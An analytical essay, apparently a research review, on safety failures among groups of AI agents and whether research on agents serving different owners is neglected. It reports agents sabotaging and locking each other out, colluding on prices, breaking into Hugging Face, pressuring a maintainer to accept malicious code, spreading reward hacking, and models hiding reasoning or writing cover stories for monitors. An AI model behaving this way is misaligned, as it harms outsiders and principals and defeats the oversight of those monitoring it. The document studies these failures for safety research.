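A few experiments give agents conflicting goals. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team on 13 August 2026, describes one that it calls a turf war. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at the start. Over four hours, they typically concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work, lock each other out and disguise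 their own programs.

The team ran 120 such episodes per model. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98 per cent of those with the much newer Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many truces the agents apologised, cleaned up and asked for a human to decide. Several Mythos 5 groups instead held a contest to see which version ran fastest. The agent writing in Rust, one of the three languages, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other agents gave up the tasks their users had set.

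The three instructions did not come from real people with opposing interests. The closest everyday case is three employees of one company who give incompatible orders, which they would normally settle by asking their boss. The agents' request for a human decision fits this case well. The contest is more relevant to multi/multi delegation. If the three agents had worked for rival companies, two of them would have bargained away their principals' wishes without asking, in a contest that one party had tilted.

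The same report includes a pricing game that comes closer to a case with separate principals. Between three and eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. In theory, competition should push the price down almost to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The sellers cooperated successfully, but this would have meant higher prices for customers, whom no agent represented.

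Agents that could not communicate could also harm each other. In another of the team's experiments, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. Each wrote programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, studied this kind of overuse more systematically. Four copies of a model each played a household with solar power and a battery, and each had to keep its own electricity running. They shared an energy reserve that refills like a fish stock. If it holds *S* units and has room for *K*, it gains

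*r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*)

each round, where *r* is the rate of renewal. The gain is greatest when the reserve is half full, where it equals *rK*/4. With *K* = 60 kWh and *r* = 0.611, this is 9.17 kWh a round. After using their own batteries, the four households needed 11 kWh, so meeting every need would empty the reserve. To prevent that, each household had to give up about 0.46 kWh of its 10 kWh of nightly demand, leaving aside wear on the reserve.

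In 29 of 30 runs under these conditions, agents using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI had practically emptied the reserve before the 24 rounds were over. Raising *r* to 0.917, which increases the maximum gain to 13.75 kWh, was enough for all three models to preserve the reserve.

Part of this failure may have been poor planning, which hurt each agent by its own standard, rather than a failure to cooperate. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely selfish households would do if each planned ahead. If each round counts 95 per cent as much as the one before, these households keep the reserve healthy without any agreement. If it counts 90 per cent as much, they drain it, while a planner acting for all four would still save it. The AI agents behaved much like the less patient households. They couldn't communicate, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether they would have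 struck a deal.

### Three incidents with many agents

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, reviews the most prominent real cases and notes that many agents took part in each.

In one incident, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers. They exchanged messages through a channel nobody had meant them to use, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and used models that refused less often than usual, so the case may be weak evidence about ordinary use. In a second incident, during testing by UK AISI, Mythos 5 tried to pressure an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code. Copies in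 separate test runs also coordinated through public websites. In a third, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage. One Claude agent split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, and others carried them out.

All three cases are single/multi, meaning one principal with multiple AI systems. OpenAI was the only principal in the first case and UK AISI in the second, and neither wanted an attack on outsiders, so these were alignment failures. The third case was misuse because the hackers got what they wanted, although Anthropic's rules forbade what they did. None of the three involved agents of different principals that failed to reach an agreement, and in two of them the agents cooperated too well.

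### Can safe individuals form an unsafe group?

Critch's arithmetic about a million operations also applies to teams. If 100 agents each do one run independently, and each has a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test, the chance that at least one cheats is about 55 per cent.

Cheating can spread from one AI agent to its teammates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, working in teams and able to see each other's submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent also cheated, and when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34 per cent still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

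Groups of agents can also turn a small error into an accepted fact without any cheating. In the AI Village, a public project in which 27 agents from different developers usually share one goal, agents built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the agents recorded a polite rejection from Heifer International as a sign of interest. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that the charity used the tool for more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. This is an anecdote, since Kozobarich observed the Village as a visitor.

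So groups can be much less safe than tests of their members would suggest. But the members were not perfectly safe either. In one of Vaid's conditions, 33 per cent of agents cheated before they had seen any other agent do so, and in Ying and colleagues' study even the most cautious model refused only 29 of the 49 harmful requests when it worked alone. The experiments show groups magnifying their members' existing faults, and don't test Großmann's stronger claim that perfectly aligned systems can make a harmful whole.

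### Does aligning each agent better help the group?

The strongest evidence is Shen and colleagues' comparison of two generations of Claude. Opus 4.5 had undergone more safety testing for work as an agent than Opus 4.1. The table gives their ethics scores on the scale from 0 to 1. The last column comes from adding up the effects Shen and colleagues estimated.

| Setting | Team compared with single agent, Opus 4.1 | Team compared with single agent, Opus 4.5 | Change in the team's own score |
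|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.50 |
| News recommender | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.21 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.17 |

In two settings, the newer model almost closed the gap between teams and single agents. In the third, the team and the single agent both improved and the gap stayed the same, and Shen and colleagues conclude that better individual alignment doesn't reliably carry over to teams. Someone who cares about how much harm teams do would still count all three as progress. The two models differ in ability as well as alignment, so the comparison can't show which made the difference. Safer teams also earned less, and in the consultancy the team's business score fell by about 0.58.

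Making individual agents better could help even more where behaviour spreads between them. Suppose, as a simplification, that each agent has four neighbours who haven't yet cheated, and that a cheat spreads to each of them with a probability of 0.44, like the figure in Vaid's networks. Each cheat then causes an average of 4 × 0.44 = 1.76 more, and cheating grows until it runs out of new agents. If training cut the probability to 0.20, each cheat would cause only 0.8 more on average. A single cheat would then lead to an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cheats, including the first, before the spread died out. Anderson cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is easy to limit at present.

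The results for agents with conflicting goals are more mixed. Mythos 5's truces are encouraging, but the strongest models often locked out their rivals before making peace. In the energy experiment, telling the models to reason harder greatly reduced the damage for Google's model but made no significant difference for the other two.

Training an agent to protect its own principal can make things worse for others. Anthropic trained Claude to resist manipulation by hostile agents and to do well in business. According to Anderson, Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened its rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Single-principal methods can therefore influence some behaviour between competitors, since the developer only changed how it trained its own model.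 However, it took a test with competitors to discover the problem, and Anderson found that few of the safety reports that companies publish with new models include one.

### How much of this bears on multi/multi failure?

| Evidence | Kind of delegation | Did the agents serve different parties? | Who bore the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, website actions | single/single | no | website owners |
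| Anthropic, hacking exercises | single/single | no | outside companies |
| Gray Swan, cheating | single/single | no | users, sometimes other teams |
| Shen and colleagues | single/multi | no | customers and patients, in simulation |
| Ying and colleagues | single/multi | no | targets of harmful requests, in simulation |
| Vaid | single/multi | no | the team's principal |
| Anderson, three incidents | single/multi | no | outside organisations and individuals |
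| Anthropic, turf war | between single/multi and multi/multi | conflicting orders, no real parties | whoever gave the losing orders |
| Anthropic, pricing game | multi/multi in form | separate profits, no real parties | customers |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | multi/multi in form | separate needs, no real parties | the agents themselves |

Most of the evidence called multi-agent concerns one principal. Some of it still applies to many principals, because some of the mechanisms don't depend on whom an agent serves. Agents of different companies that share a forum could copy each other's bad habits, as agents on the same team do. If the companies use the same model, their agents could also all make the same choice at the same moment. The Frontier Red Team saw agents do this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they all stopped cooperating at once and reduced their own rewards.

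The three experiments with separate goals don't clearly favour either side of the 2021 debate. Agents reached agreements, sometimes very quickly, as Christiano and Shulman would expect of capable systems. But the sellers' agreement harmed people outside it, and two users in the contest between programming languages didn't get what they had asked for. No human principal in these experiments could choose to give up oversight to keep pace with a rival, the step that drives the Production Web.

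### From small failures to catastrophic ones

Small failures happen often enough to estimate their rates. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three of the four break-ins. Counting one transcript per break-in, that is about one in 47,000 runs. These were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, so the rate in normal use should be far lower.

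Estimating the rate of catastrophes from such records is much harder. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found no case worse than the four it already knew. But most of these agents were doing tests and had no opportunity to cause a disaster. Copies of one model are also not independent trials. Anderson argues that the Hugging Face break-in shows how a whole group of copies can go wrong together in a situation that sets one of them off. It would therefore be misleading to apply the usual statistical rule, which is that if an event hasn't occurred in *n* independent trials, its probability per trial is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. The rule would give a limit of one in 160 million, well beyond the reliability Critch thought a million operations would need.

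The clean record may be due more to the models' limits than to their good behaviour. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a research group that tests AI models, includes 25 cases in which agents both overstepped their instructions and deceived someone. METR judged that keeping a rogue copy running against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the agents' observed abilities. It also found that no agent had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine checks could have caught every case. Both findings could change as models improve.

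Simulations have the opposite weakness. Their designers can create the conflict they want to study, but they choose situations likely to produce failure, and the losses are imaginary. A drained reserve in a 24-round game shows that this kind of failure can happen, but it can't be used to estimate *q*, which is how often companies or countries would let it happen when their own survival was at stake.

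Failures between principals may also be harder to notice. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it held all of them. When the agents of two companies meet, each company normally has only its own agent's records, and a pricing agreement or gradual overuse of a shared resource can look harmless in either company's records. The lack of known multi/multi incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a similar lack of single/single incidents would be.

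## Is multi/multi research neglected?

Failures between AI systems with different owners may be hard to notice, but that matters less if many researchers are looking for them. In 2020 Critch and Krueger thought few were, because research on catastrophic risk from AI had concentrated on one person and one system. A problem is neglected if it receives little effort relative to its importance. Counts of papers, tests and grants measure the effort but not the importance, which Critch and his critics still disagree about.

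### Critch's scores for ten fields

In the November 2020 post, Critch gave ten existing research fields scores out of 10 for how much they help existential safety and how neglected they were. He scored neglect for 2015 and 2020 and forecast it for 2030. He called all the scores "entirely subjective".

| Field | Kind | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
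| Robustness to changed conditions | zero/single | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | zero/single | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | zero/multi | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | single/single | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | single/single | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | single/single | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | single/single | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
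| Fairness | multi/single | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | multi/multi | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch's case for fields with several principals depends more on helpfulness than on neglect. The three fields with several principals have an average neglect score of 5 for 2020, compared with 4 for the four single/single fields. The average helpfulness scores are 7 and 4.75. The most neglected field in the table, agent foundations, involves no particular human. Critch thought one small organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made about half of the world's progress in it.

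He explains the neglect scores mostly by whether any single company has a financial reason to fund the work. Companies can't sell products that break when conditions change, so they pay for robustness. Advertisers have always wanted to know what people prefer. He expected interpretability to become much less neglected because developers would need to understand their systems to improve them. But he expected side effects to stay neglected, especially harm that several parties cause together, because courts find it easier to punish harm when one party is responsible.

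Alignment researchers are more likely to reject preference learning's score of 1 for helpfulness than any other score. Critch argued that progress on alignment lets companies deploy powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties. Someone who expects alignment failure to cause most of the loss would score preference learning much higher, and could then call it neglected despite its funding.

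Critch also used "neglect" in two senses. He gave human–robot interaction a neglect score of 4 for 2020 because he wanted most AI researchers to move into it, but wrote that he would have given it about 3 based on its size alone.

### Counting papers

Nobody seems to have published a count of safety papers by number of principals. The closest evidence is *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which compares 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. The safety papers came from an existing collection, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They stopped collecting in July 2025.

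An AI model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The two researchers checked 272 of the results. Only 163 papers, or 4.6 per cent, did more than mention the other field in passing. A second model sorted the arguments in those 163 papers into 15 themes. The rarest theme, which appeared in six papers, was that AI systems that are safe individually may not be safe together. It covered collusion, coordination failures, and failures that affect many systems at once.

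This figure doesn't measure the total amount of research on many AI systems, because a paper on collusion that never discusses ethics would not be among the 163. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list collusion between agents among the concerns they found almost only in safety research. The six papers show that the two fields rarely overlap on this subject. They overlap more often on competition between developers, which about one in seven of the 163 papers discussed. Most of those papers agreed that races undermine safety precautions and differed mainly on whether promises to cooperate can be made credible.

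The other half of the collection weakens the claim of neglect. One of the ethics conferences has published 942 papers since 2018, and its name includes fairness and accountability, two of Critch's three fields with several principals. A count of only self-described AI safety work would miss these papers. However, few of the ethics papers study how AI agents interact, and Critch noted that most fairness research isn't done with existential safety in mind. Economists and political scientists have also studied cartels, bargaining and arms control for decades, though rarely with AI systems as the parties.

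Companies have published less on the subject. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 61 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They listed multi-agent safety as one of three approaches that might progress slowly without funding or work from governments, charities or universities. The collection ends before companies began widely selling teams of agents, so it is better evidence about 2024 than about today.

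More recent papers describe a similar imbalance. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) says that safety research has largely focused on individual models, and Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says that most safety evaluations analyse models in isolation. Both papers argue for more multi-agent research, so their writers had reasons to emphasise the gap.

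Growth in the number of multi/multi papers would not by itself show that the gap was closing, because AI research as a whole has grown so fast. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how safety research treats race, draws on 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. One of them, NeurIPS, accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025. A subject would have needed 2.8 times as many papers at NeurIPS in 2025 as in 2020 to keep its share.

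### A common list of risks

Researchers now at least have a shared vocabulary. In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by its research director Lewis Hammond and many colleagues. It names three ways in which groups of AI systems fail:

- **Miscoordination:** agents that want the same thing fail to act together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
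- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when people don't want them to.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make such failures more likely, including differences in what agents know, effects that spread through networks, unstable dynamics, and groups of agents that act like a single new agent with its own goals.

This report has become the standard reference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite it for the importance of multi-agent risks, Pierucci and colleagues summarise its three types of failure in their review of earlier work, and the largest funding call on the subject names it as an inspiration. But the three types, miscoordination, conflict and collusion, don't specify whom the agents serve. Miscoordination can happen among one company's agents, conflict usually needs principals with different interests, and collusion can occur in either setting. A paper that cites the report may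 therefore be about single/multi or multi/multi delegation.

Pierucci and colleagues point to another limit of such lists. A list can show that agents sometimes herd or collude, but not which rules of interaction are enough to cause it, or whether it happens only in groups above a certain size. They propose building the suspected cause into a simulation and seeing whether the problem appears. In their example, AI agents share a news feed, and the experimenters vary the number of likes on each story and the order of the stories to find out what makes agents flock to the same ones. If a cause turns out to be a setting that a platform's designers chose, the designers can change it.

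General plans for AI safety now also cover groups of agents. In May 2026 researchers, companies and government bodies met in Singapore to update a set of global research priorities, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They called for adversarial tests of agents that work together and for ways to identify agents, so that people can trace what each one did. They also included "multi-agent stability" in ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but listed practice on multi-agent systems as one of the less settled areas. A single company can test how its own agents work together, but identifying agents matters most when they have different owners.

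### Whose agents do the benchmarks test?

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, seem at first to contradict the claim of neglect. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found 40 benchmarks of agent safety published between April 2023 and March 2026. They sorted them into ten categories of risk, placing some in more than one. Nine focus on multi-agent risks, the most of any category, compared with seven on attacks on an agent's memory, six on loss of control, and four on agents that pursue the wrong goal.

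Six of the nine, however, test groups of agents that work for one owner:

- PsySafe gives some agents in a team "dark" personality traits and measures whether harmful behaviour spreads.
- AgentLeak looks for private data in the messages and memory that agents share.
- BAD-ACTS places a compromised agent in a team, where it tries to manipulate the others.
- SafeAgents compares ways of organising a team. In one test, attacks succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time against a single agent and 83.7 per cent against a team with a central manager.
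- TAMAS tries six types of attack on teams in fields such as healthcare and finance.
- Colosseum looks for secret coalitions within a group that is supposed to cooperate, for example in sharing out a hospital's resources.

Two benchmarks come closer to multi/multi delegation. ColludeBench has agents act as two sellers setting prices and as bidders in an auction. When the agents secretly colluded, consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get beyond the price they pay, fell from 79.3 to zero. MAGPIE gives agents private information and tasks that they can complete only by sharing some of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed up to 50.7 per cent of the sensitive information despite instructions not to, and GPT-5 up to 35.1 per cent.

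The last of the nine, MultiAgentFraudBench, is harder to classify. Its agents work together to defraud people on social platforms, so the fraudsters and their targets have opposing interests, but the danger is mainly misuse.

So two or three of the 40 benchmarks (5 to 8 per cent) test agents that serve different parties. Li and colleagues also found that all nine multi-agent benchmarks use isolated test environments and give agents fixed tools. No benchmark in their collection tests how errors cascade between agents in real use. Their search ended in March 2026, so they missed later tests such as the Frontier Red Team's pricing game.

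### Three kinds of work called "multi-agent"

These benchmarks show why counting "multi-agent" research can mislead. The label covers three kinds of work, and different people have reasons to fund each.

Engineers try to make teams of agents more productive, for example by dividing a programming job among them, and companies fund this work because they can sell the result. Critch expected companies to use multi-agent reinforcement learning mostly to run fleets of interacting machines, so he gave the field a 2 for helpfulness and forecast that it would not be neglected at all by 2030. Most of this work isn't about safety, so including it would make multi/multi research look far better supported than it is.

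An owner's incentive to make its agents safe together depends on who would be harmed. A bank whose agents leak customers' data may lose those customers, so it has a reason to pay for a test like AgentLeak. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, like the low-income borrowers that a consultancy targeted in Shen and colleagues' simulation.

Research on safety between different owners' agents has the weakest commercial support. If two sellers' agents fix prices, the sellers gain at their customers' expense, so neither has a reason to fund research that would prevent it. Better ways for agents to prove their commitments would help every company, including those that paid nothing. Some of this work is profitable, since a marketplace that wants agents to trade on it needs to keep out fraud. The 2026 joint funding call described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety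 for a Multi-Agent World* therefore asks applicants whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes a commercial solution unlikely.

The call also states that most current cases involve teams of agents run by one principal, while groups of agents from different owners are only beginning to appear. This is a reason to expect less research on mixed-owner groups, and some would say it is too early for more. Critch argued in 2020 that research has to come before the need, because governments rarely demand what nobody knows how to build.

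Security researchers have started to draw the same distinction. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", September 2026) surveys attacks on groups of AI agents and cites seven earlier surveys that focus on multi-agent systems. Its stated contribution is to organise the subject around actions that cross from one principal to another, whereas earlier surveys mostly organised it by component, type of attack or design. In computer security, "principal" can mean any party whose authority a system checks, sometimes including an AI agent, so the survey also covers attacks within one owner's team of agents.

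### Money and people

The joint call of June 2026 offers up to $10 million from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Google's charitable arm and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Universities and non-profit organisations could apply for up to $300,000 for exploratory work, or up to $1 million for larger projects, each lasting one to two years. The full $10 million would pay for between 10 and 33 projects if each received the maximum for its type. The funders want test environments such as virtual marketplaces, theories of how networks of agents fail, secure systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor large groups of agents.

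By December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed 12 grants, worth a little over $3 million in total. The two largest, of $500,000 each, went to a Carnegie Mellon laboratory that studies the game theory of cooperation between AI systems and to a Stanford project on how people judge whether an agent is helping or hindering another. Another grant paid for a contest in which agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and 117 teams entered. One of the 12 is multi/single research, because it is about combining a group's preferences into one AI system's behaviour.

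ARIA has a bigger budget for related work. Its *Funded projects* describes Scaling Trust, a programme with nearly £50 million for tools and basic research that let AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. Two teams work on theory, including models that learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer. These proofs could make it harder for an uncooperative AI to pass for a cooperative one. But other teams put watermarks into robots' movements or supply manufacturing data, so only part of the budget goes to preventing the failures that worry Critch.

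Spending on alignment is harder to establish. *Technical AI Safety Research*, an undated wiki article, estimates that technical safety research as a whole receives $80–130 million a year and employs more than 500 dedicated researchers. That is $160,000–260,000 per researcher, which seems too little to cover salaries and computing at the leading companies, so the estimate probably leaves out much of what they spend.

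| Money | Amount | Rough amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research, wiki estimate | $80–130 million a year | $80–130 million |
| Joint call of 2026 | up to $10 million | $5 million over two years |
| ARIA's Scaling Trust | nearly £50 million | $16 million, if spent over four years |
| Cooperative AI Foundation grants, 2021–2024 | a little over $3 million | under $1 million |

The joint call alone equals 4 to 6 per cent of the wiki's estimate. Adding all of ARIA's programme raises the share to between 16 and 27 per cent, assuming the programme lasts four years and a pound is worth $1.30. The lower range seems closer to the truth, because much of ARIA's money pays for general infrastructure and the estimate for safety research is probably too low. The calculation also leaves out what companies spend on multi-agent safety, such as the work of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team.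 A share near 5 per cent would be small for a problem that Critch considers the main danger, but it would surprise Christiano or Shulman less.

The supply of people is also small. Granted AI's *Mozilla Is Funding AI That Strengthens Democracy* (2026), a blog post by a grant-search company, reports that the Cooperative AI Foundation started with $15 million from the funder Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation runs summer schools and offers doctoral fellowships, with stipends of up to $40,000 a year for the strongest candidates in 2026. It appointed its first chief executive only in September 2026. There doesn't seem to be a count of researchers working on safety between different owners' agents to compare with the wiki's 500.

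### How well has Critch's forecast held up?

With four years left until 2030, Critch's forecasts look most accurate for fields that companies had a reason to fund. Preference learning is now a standard part of training chatbots, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that learning human preferences and values was perhaps the most striking overlap between the methods of safety and ethics research. Companies also now sell multi-agent systems, but most of today's agent teams are language models that exchange messages, while Critch was writing about agents that learn together by trial and error. He listed no existing field under single/multi delegation, which is the kind that most multi-agent benchmarks now test.

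Critch doubted that multi-agent researchers would take more interest in society unless arguments like his changed the field's thinking. The arguments seem to have had some effect, since the funders of the 2026 call cite his report with Krueger among the earlier work they build on. The need for a special call also supports his doubt.

Critch's forecast that the neglect score for accountability will fall from 7 to 5 is plausible so far. Among the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as truly combining safety and ethics, 13 of the 38 from the safety side discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reports. Only one of the 21 from the ethics side did. Safety researchers have taken up a subject that Critch associated with other fields, although these numbers are too small to show a trend.

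Critch's table has no row for safety between agents with different owners. On his scale, this area probably deserves a higher neglect score today than the 5 he forecast for accountability, since two or three of 40 benchmarks cover it and it gets perhaps a twentieth of the money. The most neglected part may be testing in real conditions, because rival companies would have to pool their agents' records.

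## What does one more researcher add in each field?

A field that gets perhaps a twentieth of the money isn't automatically the best place for the next researcher. Someone who joins it may find only what AI would have found a year later, or may make matters worse. But someone who joins the larger field may do work that a company would have paid somebody else to do. Critch's case for multi/multi research relies heavily on that possibility.

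### Will companies solve single/single alignment for profit?

In the 2021 debate, Critch said he would change his mind and advise extra researchers to make alignment easier and cheaper if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. He didn't expect them to stop, given how the industry works. Until they did, he wanted extra researchers to study how companies and countries with powerful AI will bargain with and govern each other.

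His advice was for newcomers, mainly people who would otherwise have gone on to make AI more capable. He told Christiano that he didn't want existing alignment researchers to switch unless the subject attracted them.

Christiano pointed out that in Critch's own story the companies try to make their systems do what they want, and fail. Extra work may still help when companies are already trying, depending on how much work the problem needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies will do 4,000 researcher-years of alignment work before AI becomes dangerous. If the amount needed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10,000, they have a 40 per cent chance of success. Each further researcher-year then adds 0.01 percentage points, as much as the first did.

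But nobody knows even the rough size of the problem. Suppose instead that the work needed is equally likely to be between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years, between 1,000 and 10,000, or between 10,000 and 100,000. One more researcher-year then adds about 0.004 percentage points to the chance of solving the problem if companies do 4,000, and ten times as much if they do only 400. Critch's argument works better on this assumption, but company effort still reduces the value of an extra researcher without eliminating it.

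Companies are still working on alignment. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.) Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. That is more than a fifth of the 500 dedicated researchers in the wiki estimate for the whole field. Investors don't seem to have minded, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares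 jumped on the news.

Six days before the announcement, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on internal debates at the two companies, which more than two dozen sources had described to Axios. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and researchers had found no technical way to control the most advanced ones. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them.

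Read literally, Critch's test gives him no reason to change his mind. But the reports fit Christiano's description of companies that try and may fail, which the test doesn't cover. Profit gives companies a reason to fix the faults their customers notice. A model that produces a convincing cover story looks fine to customers, so companies have the least incentive to fix the kind of failure that worries these employees most.

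Amodei thinks market forces can do better than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He also accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees, adds that Anthropic is winning that race, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

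The events of 2026 support Christiano on this first claim, but they don't show that every extra alignment researcher is equally useful. The models that frighten the staff are unreleased, so outsiders can't study them without the companies' help.

### Does alignment research only bring release forward?

Critch also made a stronger claim in his November 2020 post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, that contributions to alignment are generally unhelpful to existential safety because they hasten the release of powerful systems. This claim depends on his assumption that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so that further research changes the release date but not the reliability of what they sell. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for example by releasing a system when the sum of its reliability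 and speed reaches some level.

Suppose a system now scores 70 for reliability and 50 for speed, and its speed improves by 10 points a year. Its reliability improves by 5 points a year with ordinary alignment work and by 10 with extra work.

| Release rule | Alignment work | Released after | Reliability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 90 (Critch) | ordinary | 4 years | 90 | 90 |
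| Reliability reaches 90 (Critch) | extra | 2 years | 90 | 70 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 160 (Christiano) | ordinary | 2 years 8 months | 83 | 77 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 160 (Christiano) | extra | 2 years | 90 | 70 |

With these numbers, the extra work leads to the same release under either rule. Critch and Christiano disagree about what the company would have done without that work. On Critch's rule, it would have waited two more years, which governments could have used to negotiate treaties. On Christiano's, it would have waited only eight months and then sold a less reliable system. Even on Critch's rule, the earlier system is also slower, which may make it less dangerous.

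Neither rule fits 2026 perfectly. Anthropic held back its next model until it could meet a higher standard, much as Critch would predict. But the standard stays fixed in Critch's model, and Anthropic had just raised its own. Competition also seems to limit how long a company will wait. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The cheating rates Gray Swan measured differ almost eightyfold between models, which would be odd if the whole industry waited for the same reliability.

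Christiano noted in 2021 that the companies in the Production Web follow his rule, since they adopt less aligned systems to move faster. Critch answered that companies wait until a system is reliable enough to benefit its owners, and that this threshold is much lower than the one society needs. They did not settle the question, partly because much of the information about companies' standards is confidential. Critch did agree that, for any given release date, better alignment is good.

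His worry would matter less if someone else set the threshold. Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security improve as well (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Under such a law, alignment research would still bring releases forward, but only for systems that met the standard. One commenter on the 2020 post wrote that better alignment methods make a law like this easier to demand, because companies can no longer say that nobody knows how to comply.

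### Can aligned AI do the cooperation research later?

Kosoy argued that once people can align one AI system with one user, they can ask that system to design others that cooperate. Shulman similarly thought that aligned systems, once they were smart enough, could train groups of agents to work together themselves. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI.

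The argument is stronger today than when they made it. An unreleased version of Claude has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Such systems could probably prove theorems about agents that make binding commitments to each other easily, so a person who spends a year proving one may get the result only slightly sooner than an AI would.

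The results may still come too late. Suppose people would need ten years to develop the methods that AI systems need for reliable agreements, and AI does research 20 times as fast. AI would need six months. If companies stopped human review three months after the same AI went on sale, the methods would arrive three months late. Five years of human work done in advance would have closed the gap. With a speed-up of 100 times, however, AI would finish in five or six weeks, and the early work would hardly matter.

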